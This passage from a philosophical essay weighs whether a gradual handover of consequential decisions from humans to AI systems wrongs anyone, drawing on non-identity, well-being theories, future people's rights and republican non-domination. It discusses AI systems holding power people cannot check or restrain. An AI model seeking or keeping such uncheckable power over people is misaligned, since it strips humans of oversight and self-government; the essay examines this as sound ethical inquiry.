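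If only felt welfare counts, then, the handover has no victims on the narrow view. That would be true even if the same people lived in both histories, because no generation feels worse under the handover. In depletion, by contrast, later people have harder lives, and only non-identity keeps them from counting as victims. Non-identity also means that defenders of the handover can't say it benefited the fourth generation by nine points, because the people who would have had 66 are other people.

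The non-identity problem matters more if losing influence is itself a loss. The fourth generation would then seem to have a complaint, but that problem would remove it. People born before a transfer of power could still complain about that transfer. A woman born when people could still change half of all consequential decisions might live to see that share fall to a tenth. The later contracts can leave her worse off in the ordinary sense, because she would have existed whether or not her contemporaries signed them. Her grandson, born after the last transfer of power, has less influence than she ever had, but he has no such complaint.

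One reply is that the victim is whoever fits a description. "The fourth generation" has less influence under the handover than "the fourth generation" would have had otherwise, even though the phrase picks out different people in each history. Parfit doubted that this helps, because no familiar moral principle leads from a fact about a description to a wrong done to the people who happen to fit it. (Other replies appeal to rights, which a person might have even against an act that brought them into existence.)

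Parfit thought that non-identity makes no difference to how we should act. He imagined two medical programmes that would prevent the same handicap in equally many children. One tests pregnant women and treats the fetus. The other tests women before they conceive and asks those with a temporary condition that causes the handicap to wait two months, until it has gone. If the government cancels the first programme, particular children will be worse off than they would have been, but if it cancels the second, nobody will be, because women who waited would have had different children. Parfit considered the programmes equally worth keeping, and it is hard to see why a health minister should disagree. If he was right, it matters very little that the grandson cannot complain of being worse off than he would otherwise have been. We need to know whether lives like his go worse than the lives that other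 people would have led in his place.

### What a good life contains

Hedonists think that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. On this view, the felt-welfare figures capture almost everything that matters to how well a life goes. The people in variant A lose nothing, and neither do those in variant C, whose capacity to judge and take responsibility has withered.

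The best-known objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The machine would give you any experiences you wanted while you floated in a tank, and you would believe they were real. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in for life, because we want to do things, not just feel as if we are doing them. Some of this reluctance may just be attachment to the life they already have. When the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine they had been in such a machine all along, many chose to stay.

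The people in variant A have real friends, gardens and quarrels, unlike someone in the tank. Their situation is closer to that of someone using Nozick's second device, the "result machine", which brings about in the real world whatever results its user would have brought about. Nozick found it disturbing that such machines would live our lives for us. In variant A, the machines do this only for consequential decisions, so people still live much of their lives themselves.

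Desire theorists think a life goes well to the extent that people get what they want. On this view, anyone in variant A who wants a say in how the world is run has lost something, however pleasant their days are. People who don't want a say have lost nothing, and by the fourth generation that may include most people, since they grew up in a world where nobody has one.

Philosophers distrust contentment of this kind because preferences adapt. Jon Elster used the fable of the fox, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour, to describe how people come to want only what they can get. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum made the same point about women in poor households who had learned to expect very little and reported few unmet wishes. But plenty of adaptation is healthy. A man who gives up on becoming a concert pianist and comes to love teaching hasn't deceived himself. The fourth generation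 isn't quite like the fox either, because its members never tried to get what they lack.

One way to separate good adaptation from bad is to ask what people would want if they understood the alternatives. This test makes sense in variant A, where people can judge as well as anyone today. They could read history, discuss what self-government was like and decide whether they miss it. Probably only some would. The test fails in variant C because people there have lost the capacity to give an informed answer, and restoring it would turn them into different people.

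Objective-list theorists hold that some things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Typical lists include knowledge, friendship, achievement and autonomy. The people in variant A can have knowledge and friendship in full, and they can write novels or raise children, but they lack large-scale achievement and a share in governing themselves. We can quantify the loss if we suppose that influence simply adds to felt welfare, that complete human control would be worth 12 points to each person, and that people under retained control keep a 90 per cent share throughout.

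| Generation | Well-being under handover | Well-being under retained control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.8 | 70.8 |
| 2 | 71.0 | 72.8 |
| 3 | 71.2 | 74.8 |
| 4 | 75.0 | 76.8 |

Each later generation is now worse off than its counterpart would have been without the handover, but still better off than its parents, so nobody who compared their own life with their parents' would notice that anything had gone wrong. This result depends on the 12 points, because the second and third generations are worse off than their counterparts only if complete control is worth more than 7.5 points to each person, and the fourth only if it is worth more than 10.

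A single voter in a country of fifty million has almost no effect on national policy, and most of us don't think our lives go badly because of it. If influence matters to well-being only through what each person can change, the ordinary citizen in variant A has lost very little. The loss is larger if people benefit from belonging to a community that runs its own affairs, much as a member of an orchestra shares in the concert. I don't know of any argument that establishes how large that benefit is, so a critic who needs it to exceed ten points is relying on an assumption that is less certain than it looks in the table.

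People in variant C lose more on almost any objective list, because they can't properly exercise judgement in their private lives either. The usual objection to such lists is that something can hardly be good for a person who doesn't care about it. Peter Railton, who pressed this objection, required only that a person's good would appeal to them if they were rational and aware. The people in variant C fall short of being rational and aware, so their indifference to judgement is weak evidence that they do well without it.

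### Bad states and thresholds

Perhaps an act can harm a person without making them worse off than they would otherwise have been. In Seana Shiffrin's example, someone drops a gold bar from the sky as a gift, and it hits you on the head. You are better off overall, but the blow still harmed you. Elizabeth Harman similarly holds that an act harms people if it puts them in a bad state, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her list of such states: "pain, mental or physical discomfort, disease, deformity, disability, or death". On this account, an act can harm the child it creates, so non-identity doesn't rule out harm.

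Nothing on Harman's list describes variant A. A critic could add powerlessness to the list, but critics of non-comparative harm already complain that nobody has said what belongs on it and why. Shiffrin's explanation of harm is more promising. She connects harm with a gulf between people's will and their circumstances, and in variant A people who badly want a say live with such a gulf, while those who are content without one do not.

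Variant C fits the list better. If a drug left one adult today cheerful but unable to weigh a decision or answer for it, we would call the result a disability whether or not the patient minded. The case is less clear when everyone is affected, because if a bad state means falling short of what is normal for human beings, a universal change might shift the norm. But if a whole population went blind, its members would still be blind, and an inability to judge seems much the same.

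Lukas Meyer's threshold account measures harm against a minimum. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, an act harms someone only if it brings them into existence below that threshold or causes them to be below it later. It must also be true that they would not be in that state if the agent had left them alone. If the agent can't avoid causing such harm, the act counts as harming them only if the agent fails to minimise it. On this account, someone can be harmed even if they could not have been better off, because they are worse off than they ought to be.

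Taken alone, the threshold condition misses some obvious harms. A thief who steals a rich man's convertible still leaves him far above any sensible threshold. Meyer therefore prefers to count an act as harmful if it meets either the threshold condition or the ordinary comparative one. This combination suits the handover rather well, because the comparative condition can cover the woman who loses influence during her lifetime and the threshold condition can cover her grandson.

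Whether the grandson is below the threshold depends on what the threshold measures. Bonnie Steinbock asks whether a life holds a reasonable promise of good things such as pleasure, learning and relationships. Nussbaum's list of central capabilities is more demanding and includes practical reason and political participation. John Rawls thought each generation must leave the next enough to establish and preserve just institutions.

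| What the threshold measures | Variant A | Variant C |
|---|---|---|
| Basic needs | Above | Above |
| Satisfied preferences | Above, if people are content | Above |
| Steinbock's decent minimum | Above | Probably above |
| Nussbaum's capabilities | Below on participation | Below on participation and practical reason |
| Rawls's just institutions | Disputed | Probably below |

Variant A falls below a threshold only if the threshold already includes a share in government, so someone who doubts that powerlessness is bad will choose another threshold. Variant C fails on more grounds, because people can't do much to preserve a just institution if they can't judge whether it is just.

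Thresholds also have the awkward implication that we have reason not to create people who would fall below the line, but no reason to create people above it. If the people in variant A are below the line, they have a complaint, but the fifth generation in variant B has none because it never exists. The third generation could then prevent the harm of powerlessness by having no descendants, which few critics of the handover will want to recommend.

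### The people already alive

Everyone in the first generation will die whatever happens. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, observes that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, and that the key difference seems to be that others will outlive them. Being outlived could matter to the living for their own sake.

Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, asks us to suppose that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after we die at a normal age. He thinks few of us would be indifferent, and that much of what we do would seem less worth doing. His main example is cancer research, which may not succeed for a long time and would mostly benefit people in the future. Much of this distress could come from knowing that our families would die in the collision, so he turns to a second case, from P. D. James's novel *The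 Children of Men*, in which nobody has had a baby for more than twenty-five years. Everyone alive can expect a normal lifespan, but Scheffler finds it plausible that apathy and despair would spread even to pleasures such as music and food.

He infers that the existence of future strangers matters more to us, in some respects, than our own survival. We carry on with our work even though we know that everyone now alive will die. He also considers whether the last people might only dread a lonely old age with nobody to look after them. He replies that they would still see the end of humanity as a catastrophe even if robots guaranteed their comfort.

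With the robots added, the infertility case looks much like variant B. The main difference is that people in variant B choose to have no children and don't regret it. Scheffler says he is describing his own attitudes and those of people who share them, and a population that freely lets itself die out may well not share them. The AI systems also remain, and Scheffler allows that non-human successors might provide some consolation, depending on what they were like and how their history was related to ours, though he doubts they would seem as good as human ones. His psychological claims are perhaps best taken as a warning about the 75 points, since a real last generation might not be as happy as we stipulate.

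A last generation might be happy even though its projects are worth less than its members think. Scheffler distinguishes the claim that our confidence in our projects depends on believing there will be future people from the claim that the projects' value depends on there actually being any. Someone who had lost heart because there would be no future people would not regard a drug that made them believe otherwise as a real remedy, which suggests that we accept the second claim as well as the first. Scheffler leaves open whether the second claim is true of every activity. He finds it plausible for cancer research but is less certain about scholarship, and he expects friendship and relief from severe pain to matter even if there are no future people.

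Timmerman, in *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*, thinks Scheffler is too gloomy about how people ought to react. He describes Alice, who is carving an ice sculpture for a one-evening exhibition when she learns that humanity has become infertile. The same guests will admire the sculpture just as much, and it will melt by dawn as planned, so it is hard to see why her work has become less valuable. Timmerman argues that most people's projects are aimed mainly at the living, and that people could replace the rest with equally meaningful ones. The lack of successors then need not be worse overall for anyone, though lamenting it might still be appropriate. This seems right about the last generation in variant B, which has four generations' warning and every opportunity to choose projects that don't need heirs.

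In variant A there are plenty of heirs, so the cancer researcher's work keeps its beneficiaries. The people with most to lose are those whose projects required humans to stay in charge. Suppose a woman in the first generation has spent forty years building up a parliament and votes against every transfer of its powers. She exists in both histories, so non-identity doesn't affect her complaint. If the success of her life's work is part of her good, the handover leaves her worse off, even if the parliament loses its real power only after her death. A hedonist will deny this, and even a desire theorist should be careful about extending it to everyone who wanted humans to remain in control. Parfit pointed out that when I meet a sick stranger on a train and hope he recovers, his later recovery doesn't make my life go better if I never hear of it. A vague wish for humans to remain in control is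 more like that hope than like forty years of work. The handover may therefore make some people in the first generation worse off than they would otherwise have been, but probably not many, and people who lose an election suffer the same kind of loss without being wronged.

### A verdict on each variant

Person-affecting views treat human extinction very differently from changes to how people live. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) say that, in the spirit of such views, premature extinction is in itself "at worst neutral", since nobody exists who is worse off for it. They add that this doesn't apply when advanced AI shapes a future that will contain many people either way, because we are then affecting how good or bad those lives will be. Judging one such future better than another requires comparing the lives of different people. Greaves and MacAskill find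 it implausible that futures with different populations can never be compared, and they mention a method that pairs members of the smaller population with members of the larger and compares their well-being. Applied to felt welfare, this method favours the handover in all three variants, so a critic still needs a fuller account of well-being.

Person-affecting objections are weakest against variant B. The people who might have come later never exist, so they can't be worse off, and the last generation chose its situation and could live well in it. Anyone who thinks variant B is the worst of the three must appeal to something other than its effects on the people in it, perhaps the final value of humanity, which *On the survival of humanity* (2017) offers as a reason to sustain humanity.

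In variant A, people who lose influence they wanted during their own lifetimes are probably worse off, as are people whose life's work depended on human control. Whether the contented majority of the fourth generation are badly off depends on how much belonging to a self-governing community adds to a life. It may well add something, but the case that it adds enough to outweigh nine points of felt welfare is weak.

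The claim that the handover is bad for nobody looks least secure in Variant C. A hedonist can still defend it, and people born without the capacity to judge can't say that they themselves would have been better off under retained control. But they lack a capacity that nearly every objective list of goods includes, and their condition would count as a disability in anyone alive today, so their cheerfulness is only weak evidence that this isn't bad for them.

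## Whether anyone's rights or claims are violated

A person born after the last transfer of power can't say that the transfer made his life worse, because without it he would never have existed. He might still say that his ancestors gave away something that was his. That complaint doesn't require comparing two versions of his life, so he may be the victim of a rights violation even though he isn't worse off. This argument works only if people not yet born can have rights against people alive today.

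### Rights before birth

Feinberg's *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations* (1974) describes a right as a claim, to something and against someone, that legal rules or an enlightened conscience would recognise. Philosophers disagree about what such claims are for, and the two main theories lead to opposite conclusions about the unborn.

On the will theory, defended by H. L. A. Hart and Hillel Steiner, a right gives its holder control over another person's duty. If I lend you money, my right is the choice to demand it back or let you off. People who live long after we die can do neither, so will theorists conclude that remote future people have no rights against us, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. The theory still allows claims between overlapping generations. A woman of twenty can demand that her elders stop signing away the courts, but her great-grandchildren will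 have no claim against the people who signed. The theory also has the odd implication for variant C that people who can't choose whether to insist on a right or waive it may have few rights even while they are alive.

On the interest theory, which Joseph Raz and Matthew Kramer defend, a right protects an interest of its holder, even if the holder can't exercise the right. This makes it easier to explain how a baby can have rights. Feinberg argues that only beings that have interests, or can come to have them, can have rights, because nobody can benefit or speak for a being that has none. We may have a duty to look after the Taj Mahal, but we can't owe it to the building, which has no wishes or aims. Similarly, he thinks that an elephant has interests but its species doesn't, and that if we have a duty to preserve the species, we owe it to future human beings. On his view, any right that the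 handover violates would have to belong to particular people, not to humankind.

Future people will have interests and, once they are alive, rights. We can already do things that will violate those rights, even if some philosophers are right that people who don't exist can't have anything, including rights. Feinberg thinks what really troubles us is not knowing who these people will be. But we do know that anyone living here in five centuries will want living space, fertile soil and fresh air. If we see shadowy human figures in the distance, we have a duty not to bomb them, even though we can't tell who they are or how many there are.

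Feinberg holds that future generations have rights, but only on the condition that they come to exist. He compares this with the law on unborn children, which can hold an inheritance for a child but cancels the claim if the child dies before birth. The law protects an interest the child will have if it is born, without giving it a right to be born. Feinberg likewise finds no reason to give future generations a right to come into existence.

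Feinberg tests this on a case very close to variant B. The whole world converts to an ascetic religion that requires sexual abstinence, everyone agrees to have no more children, and within decades the species ends. Feinberg tentatively concludes that this would be "deplorable, lamentable, and a deeply moving tragedy" but would violate no one's rights. He adds that if people could ever agree to this, their agreement would itself be a sign that the species was unfit to survive. If he is right that no rights are violated, a critic of variant B has to explain the tragedy without appealing to the rights of the people who never lived, and Feinberg doesn't offer such an explanation.

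### Wronged without being worse off

In variants A and C the later generations do exist, so they can have Feinberg's conditional rights. The non-identity problem seems to block their complaint, but in 1986 the philosopher James Woodward argued that an act can violate someone's rights without leaving them worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his example, in which an airline agent refuses to sell Smith a ticket because of Smith's race, and the plane then crashes and kills everyone aboard. The refusal saves Smith's life, but it is still unfair and stigmatising, and violates Smith's right against racial discrimination.

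The argument extends to acts that bring their victims into existence. Suppose a couple sign a contract to produce a child who will be a slave. Without the contract they would never have had that child, whose life may be worth living. But everyone has a right not to be born a slave, so the couple wrong the child anyway.

The ticket agent didn't know that the plane would crash, whereas the couple can foresee that their child will exist only because of the contract. Parfit used this kind of knowledge to object to rights-based arguments. If we know that someone will be glad to be alive and won't regret what we did, perhaps we may treat the right as waived. Similarly, nobody thinks a surgeon does wrong by operating without permission on an unconscious patient who needs heart surgery at once. David Velleman replied that a child who is glad to have been born hasn't thereby waived a birthright. This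 seems correct about the slave child, who could grow up to be thankful for life and still condemn the contract. Likewise, the grandson can be glad that he exists and still think his ancestors had no right to give away his share of control.

Another objection is that the argument implies that too many acts are wrong. An enslaved couple with no hope of escape know that any child of theirs will be a slave. If creating a slave always violates the child's rights, they do wrong by having a child, which is very hard to believe. A possible reply is that only the couple with the contract exploit their child, because they profit from the child's slavery. The parents of the fourth generation are more like the enslaved couple, since they can't give their children influence they barely have. So a critic can object to the transfers of power without implying that powerless people shouldn't have children.

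It is harder to show that the people who made the transfers exploited anyone. The first generation gained no felt welfare at their descendants' expense, and their descendants live more comfortably than they did. If the first generation wronged the fourth, they acted more like careless guardians than exploiters.

Woodward's argument therefore removes an obstacle but doesn't establish the right the grandson needs. Few people doubt that Smith had a right against racial discrimination or that nobody may own a child. A right of each person to some real share of control over their society is more controversial, given how little a single voter can change today.

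### What contractualists can object to

Contractualists start from principles that no one could reasonably reject rather than from a list of rights. According to Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, the contractualist T. M. Scanlon doesn't count impersonal values as reasons for rejecting a principle, and he requires each objection to come from an individual.

Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong. It would prevent millions of people from being born, and it would end rational life and civilisation. It might also cause existing people pain or death, or traumatise them. Finneron-Burns argues that a contractualist can accept only the two reasons about harm to existing people.

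Her main argument against counting the people who would never be born has four steps.

1. To wrong someone is to fail to take their interests into account.
2. When we consider a person's interests, we ask what burdens a principle would place on them.
3. If we follow a principle that allows us not to create a certain person, that person never exists and bears no burden.
4. That person therefore has no standpoint from which to reject the principle, and we wrong no one by following it.

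Finneron-Burns supports the third step with Rivka Weinberg's idea that existence is a precondition of having interests and not itself an interest. She also warns that if possible people could object to not being created, almost everything we do might be wrong, since ordinary activities constantly prevent some people from existing. The loss of civilisation fails as grounds for a complaint for a different reason. If the value of rational life is impersonal, no individual can complain of its loss. Someone who would grieve for civilisation can object to the grief, but that objection is about trauma.

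On these grounds, a contractualist would find it hard to condemn variant B. Nobody dies early or in pain because of the decision to have no more children, and people make that decision without regret. A principle that forbade childlessness would require some people to have children they didn't want, and they could reasonably reject it. Meyer (2026), in *Notes to Intergenerational Justice*, allows that people may have some duty to have children for the sake of those who are already alive or will live later. This could matter a great deal in an ordinary dying population, because somebody has to run the hospitals when the last people are old, but in variant B machines can do that work. The verdict might change if even a small minority longed for grandchildren and couldn't bear being the last, though a contractualist would then be objecting to their distress rather than to the end of humanity.

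People in variants A and C are better placed to object because they exist. In earlier work that Beard and Kaczmarek discuss, Finneron-Burns allows that we can wrong people without harming them if we ignore the interests that come with a standpoint someone could occupy. It then matters less that a different history would have produced different people. Whoever lives in the fourth generation can object to a principle that leaves them with no say and no way to get one.

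Someone could also object to a principle that forbids the handover, because it would leave the fourth generation's felt welfare nine points lower. If these were the only two principles, the question would be whether influence is worth those nine points. But people could adopt a principle that lets them delegate decisions to AI systems as long as later generations can take them back. If that principle preserved most of the extra comfort, the fourth generation would have a strong objection to a permanent transfer, since others would lose little by meeting it. The objection would be weaker if people had to stay practised at governing to keep the power to reverse the transfer, and if this practice slowed progress considerably.

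In variant C, the people affected might never make the objection because they can no longer judge such things. This doesn't matter to a contractualist, who asks what someone in their position could reasonably say, not what they would actually say.

### People who might have existed

Beard and Kaczmarek think Finneron-Burns excludes possible people too quickly. They accept that a person who never exists bears no burden, but point out that avoiding burdens is at most half of what we have an interest in, since we also have an interest in benefits. They draw on Parfit's late view that we benefit people by giving them good lives. On this view, when we decide not to create someone who would have had a good life, we choose an outcome that isn't good for them over one that would have been. They see no reason why a contractualist couldn't reject a principle because it fails to benefit someone in this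 way.

The case of a miserable life is the best evidence that the effects of creating someone can matter to what we owe that person. Most people believe that we would wrong a child by knowingly giving it a life worse than never existing. If they are right, it isn't enough to reply that existence is only a precondition of having interests.

Beard and Kaczmarek also answer the worry that every possible person would have a claim against us. They argue that we can give claims to be created less weight than existing people's claims to be better off. Parfit's distinction between making an outcome worse for people and making it less good for them allows the two kinds of claim to differ in strength.

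The comparison with a miserable life has a weakness, however. If we create a miserable child, the child can complain about what we did, but nobody has a complaint whether or not we create a happy child. Beard and Kaczmarek can answer that possible benefits give us reasons even when nobody has a grievance, but many contractualists will think that this abandons justifying ourselves to each person. Beard and Kaczmarek concede that their arguments couldn't force contractualists to change their view, and they call it a legitimate position to deny that there are claims to be created.

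Even if possible people do have claims, those claims don't clearly count against the handover. In variant B, a fifth generation that would have had good lives is never born. But existing people also have claims not to bear and raise children against their will, and Beard and Kaczmarek themselves suggest that these could take priority. In variant A, both histories create the same number of people and exclude the same number. If we count only felt welfare, the people who come into existence under the handover receive the larger benefit, so possible people's claims would support it.

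### What the living owe the dead

A critic of variant B might look for victims among the dead instead. The dead can't feel anything, but Feinberg thinks some of their interests survive them. A life insurance company promises a man that it will pay his family after he dies, and nobody would buy a policy if death cancelled that promise. Feinberg also thinks a person can be injured without knowing it. If someone spreads lies about me in a distant part of the country, they injure my reputation even if I never hear of it, so my ignorance after death needn't end my claim either.

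*Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (Kaczmarek and Beard, 2020) argues that even a unanimous decision by humanity to end itself would wrong earlier people who sacrificed "life, limb and livelihood" for posterity, because extinction would make their sacrifices less worthwhile. The paper's principle applies when someone makes a great sacrifice beyond the call of duty, reasonably judging that it will enable another person to achieve a greater good. A beneficiary who then fails to promote that good wrongs the person who made the sacrifice.

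They illustrate the principle with a liver transplant. Jeff will die without one, and a stranger, Michael, donates part of his liver, which shortens his own life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months after the operation. It is natural to think Jeff has wronged Michael, even though Jeff promised him nothing.

Finneron-Burns replied in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021) that it is unclear what it means to realise the benefits of a sacrifice, and that the argument relies on an unsupported assumption about the benefits of coming into existence. She also denied that wasting a sacrifice betrays anyone's trust, since trust requires a prior agreement and we never made one with our ancestors. Suppose I give my neighbours a million dollars, hoping they will set up a college fund for their children, but they spend it on a new kitchen. Finneron-Burns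 thinks they haven't betrayed my trust.

Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, answer that the neighbours do betray it, though perhaps with adequate justification. A benefactor trusts people to respond to the moral reasons the sacrifice creates, and this trust doesn't require an agreement. They say their argument doesn't need to specify how much benefit is enough, because sacrifices can be more or less worthwhile. As for the benefits of existing, they point out that most of us are grateful to the people who prevented nuclear war during the Cold War. Many of us would never have been born after such a war, so we can't say that preventing it made us better off. They think our gratitude makes sense because being alive is good for us.

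This is an ingenious way to find a victim in variant B, but the resulting duty is modest. Kaczmarek and Beard accept that our ancestors can't oblige us to sacrifice more than they did, and that any decisive duty to them should broadly fit our own long-term interests and our idea of a good life. The people in variant B don't want children, so raising another generation out of gratitude would be a large and lasting burden for a purpose they don't share. Gratitude to the dead might therefore give them a reason to have children without making it wrong to refuse.

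Some of the dead made their sacrifices specifically for self-government, which might seem to make the argument stronger against variant A. Suffragettes went on hunger strike to win women the vote, and they might well object if their great-granddaughters lived in comfort but voted on nothing important. But Kaczmarek and Beard say that beneficiaries should respond to the reasons a sacrifice creates, not to the benefactor's wishes. If the handover gives people better lives overall, it could even make the suffragettes' sacrifices more worthwhile. To judge whether it does, we would first have to know what influence is worth, and we can't learn that from their sacrifices.

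Feinberg's view gives more weight to what the dead wanted, but he thinks their claims fade. He believes we owe it to the Kennedy brothers not to tell damaging lies about them to their contemporaries, but that historians may say what they like about Julius Caesar. By the fourth generation of the handover, the claims of those who won people the vote might have faded too.

### Waiving rights for the next generation

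Defenders of the handover can accept that later people have rights but argue that earlier generations waived those rights for them. Under the will theory, remote future people have no such rights to waive. Under the interest theory they do, but they can't waive them before they are born, so someone else would have to do it for them.

People sometimes act for others without their consent. Parents make decisions for babies, and courts can appoint a lawyer for a defendant who doesn't want one. Feinberg argues that such representatives can have wide discretion, but they have to serve the interests of the person they represent. A trustee may sell a child's shares to buy better ones, but he fails in his duty if he gives the shares away because the child will probably never miss them.

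The third generation could leave the remaining decisions with people and let its children choose for themselves whether to give them up. A trustee for the fourth generation could argue that the handover is a good exchange because it gives them nine more points of felt welfare. But the children could still make that exchange later, with less comfort while they decided, whereas nobody can reverse the handover. A trustee who doubts what a child will want therefore has good reason to keep the choice open. Parfit's surgeon also acts without asking, but the surgeon's patient will die without immediate treatment, and nobody in the test case faces such an emergency.

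The French constitution of 1793, which never came into force, contains a similar principle, that one generation cannot subject future generations to its laws. Defenders of the handover might answer that every generation makes permanent decisions for the next, for instance when it builds a city or lets a language die. This is true, but later people can usually respond with decisions of their own, and in the test case they have lost the means to do so.

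### What the law protects

UNESCO's 1997 Declaration on the Responsibilities of the Present Generations Towards Future Generations addresses the ending in variant B most directly. Its article on the maintenance and perpetuation of humankind says that present generations should strive to ensure that humankind continues, with due respect for human dignity, and that nobody may undermine the nature and form of human life. The article sets out a responsibility but doesn't give unborn people a right to exist. A critic of variant C could cite the words about the nature of human life, although the drafters probably had genetic engineering in mind, since UNESCO adopted a declaration on the human genome at the same session. Another article says that future generations should enjoy full freedom of choice over their political, economic and social systems, a freedom that the people in variant A no longer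 have.

In 2023, a group of human rights experts adopted the Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations, which interpret existing human rights law as protecting people who will live in the future. The principles also state that they give no embryo or fetus a right to be born and oblige nobody to give birth, which agrees with Feinberg's view that future people have rights but no right to come into existence.

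The UN General Assembly adopted its Declaration on Future Generations in September 2024 as an annex to the broader Pact for the Future. In the declaration, governments pledged to safeguard the needs and interests of future generations. It defines these as generations that don't yet exist and will inherit the planet, which presupposes that there will be such generations.

None of these three texts is binding. UNESCO and the General Assembly issued political declarations, and the experts at Maastricht had no power to make law, though a court may find their reasoning persuasive. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights does bind the states that have ratified it, and its Article 25 gives every citizen the right to take part in public affairs, directly or through freely chosen representatives. Living citizens in variant A could invoke it, but a government that still held elections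 would reply that it had complied, even if the results affected nothing important.

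## Whether losing power is a wrong even when life goes well

People in the fourth generation may have a complaint about the machines as well as about their ancestors. The machines now hold power over them that they cannot check, and this is true however history might otherwise have gone. Philosophers in the republican tradition in political philosophy hold that such power makes people unfree even if it is never used against them. If these philosophers are right, the people in variant A, who live comfortably but without influence, all have a complaint even though none of them is worse off.

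### The kindly master

Isaiah Berlin gave the best-known statement of the view that people are free to the extent that others don't interfere with them. Republicans test this view on a slave whose kind master may legally whip him at any time but mostly leaves him alone. On Berlin's view, this slave has a good deal of freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* adds a slave who studies his master's moods and gets better at staying in favour. He suffers less interference every year, so the view implies that his freedom is growing, though he is as much a slave as ever. Similarly, a colony that leaves a neglectful empire may get more laws and taxes from its own government, but few people would say that independence had made it less free.

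Philip Pettit, the main developer of the republican alternative, defines freedom as the absence of domination. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says that an agent interferes with a choice by removing an option, replacing it (for instance by attaching a penalty to it), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do one of these things. An agent dominates a person in a choice if it has the power to interfere there more or less at will. Pettit considers this power clearly objectionable when it extends to the basic liberties, the choices people need in order to flourish in their society, such as where to live and whom to associate with. He gives the example of a worker who can speak out at election time only because her employer, who could fire her for it, decides not to.

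For Pettit, freedom requires enough security, though not perfect protection, for people to look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. People can lack this security without noticing. Someone who learns years later that an official could have had them arrested on a whim was less free than they had thought.

Critics since William Paley in 1785 have suspected that non-domination is only another name for reliable non-interference. Republican theorists answer that a slave can be made safe by improving the master's character or by taking away his power, but only taking away his power makes the slave free.

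### Comfort at the machines' discretion

The decisions that the fourth generation can't change must include what the law permits, whom the police arrest and who receives food. People in variant A choose their homes and friends much as we do, but the AI systems could take away any of these choices, and nobody could stop them. In *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, Maas argues that the basic liberties of people in digital societies already depend more and more on AI systems, including some that seem innocent.

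In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) applies Pettit's theory to the hope that very powerful machines will be kind to us. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky said in 1970 that, if we were lucky, they might keep us as pets. Sparrow replies that even a kind owner is still the pet's master. He accepts that citizens can be free under a powerful government, but only if it justifies what it does in terms they accept, and if they can stop it when they aren't convinced, in the end by overthrowing it. A friendly AI might meet the first condition by consulting us about everything, but it would fail the second if it could outwit every attempt to restrain it.

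The nine extra points of felt welfare don't resolve this complaint, just as good meals don't resolve the slave's complaint. The non-identity problem doesn't defeat it either, because the complaint is about a relationship that exists now.

However, it matters why the machines in the test case would go on treating people well. If they could do otherwise and never will, they are kindly masters, but it is less clear that they can interfere at will if their design makes them unable even to want to treat people badly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), Pettit has allowed that an inner restraint can reduce domination if it disables the powerful agent as a deep-seated neurosis would. Sparrow thinks that only this sort of hard-wiring could preserve human freedom, but he doubts that we could impose it on a superintelligence and wonders whether a machine with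 such limits would count as an agent at all.

Republicans would still disagree about hard-wired kindness, because they disagree about what it takes to control power. Frank Lovett thinks effective, publicly known rules that reliably constrain it are enough. Pettit and many others want the people who live under the power to control it themselves, directly or indirectly. Machines that could never break a published code of good treatment would pass Lovett's test but fail Pettit's, because the fourth generation could read the code but not change it. So a republican who follows Lovett may have no objection to the best-designed version of variant A.

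### Who or what is the master?

Storms and diseases can ruin a person's life without dominating anyone. Pettit and Lovett infer that anyone who is dominated has a master, and that the master must be an agent. Pettit counts as an agent any system that reliably brings about some goal across a range of circumstances, guided by its representations of its surroundings. Companies and states qualify, and an AI system that runs a police force seems to as well, whether or not it has feelings. Pettit adds that a dominator must know that it can interfere, since an agent that doesn't know this isn't really able to. An AI system that plans around an accurate model of what it can do probably meets this condition, unless knowledge requires consciousness.

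Some philosophers think the master is whoever controls the AI, not the AI itself. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) considers an AI assistant that refuses to let its user buy meat. On this analysis, any coercion comes from the people who decided which values the assistant would follow, and the assistant is only their means. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) warns that an AI that faithfully serves human goals could give the few people who control it more power than any earlier technology has. Republicans are most familiar with this kind of domination, by owners, and it could easily arise during the handover. In the third generation people can still change a tenth of all consequential decisions, but those people might be a few hundred shareholders. By the fourth generation the shareholders have no influence either, so if anyone is the master in variant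 A, it must be the machines.

People might also be dominated without anyone dominating them. The nineteenth-century writers whom Alex Gourevitch calls labour republicans noticed that a worker could turn down any particular employer but had to accept one of them, because a few people owned all the land and tools. The worker was unfree even before he had a boss, so the fault seemed to lie in the structure of the economy. William Clare Roberts finds a more impersonal version in Marx, for whom the market itself dominates producers, because they must make whatever is most profitable or go out of business, even if they think something else would be better. The same would be true of AI-run firms under strong competition. A machine that would lose its place to a rival as soon as it stopped doing what was most profitable would have very little discretion for anyone to fear.

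Pettit and Lovett reply that structures give agents the means to dominate but don't dominate by themselves. Dorothea Gädeke and Rafeeq Hasan disagree. Gädeke points to a woman in a patriarchal society who avoids every man who could control her. She still lives under norms that define who she is and what she must do, and she has no say in them. A contented person in variant A is in a rather similar position. He might move between cities run by different AI systems, but he can't find one where his opinion counts.

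Pettit says that people may have a complaint of injustice even when nobody is to blame for their condition, and can address it to a bystander able to put things right, typically the state. In variant A the machines control the state, so people can address their complaint only to the power they are complaining about.

### A power nobody will use

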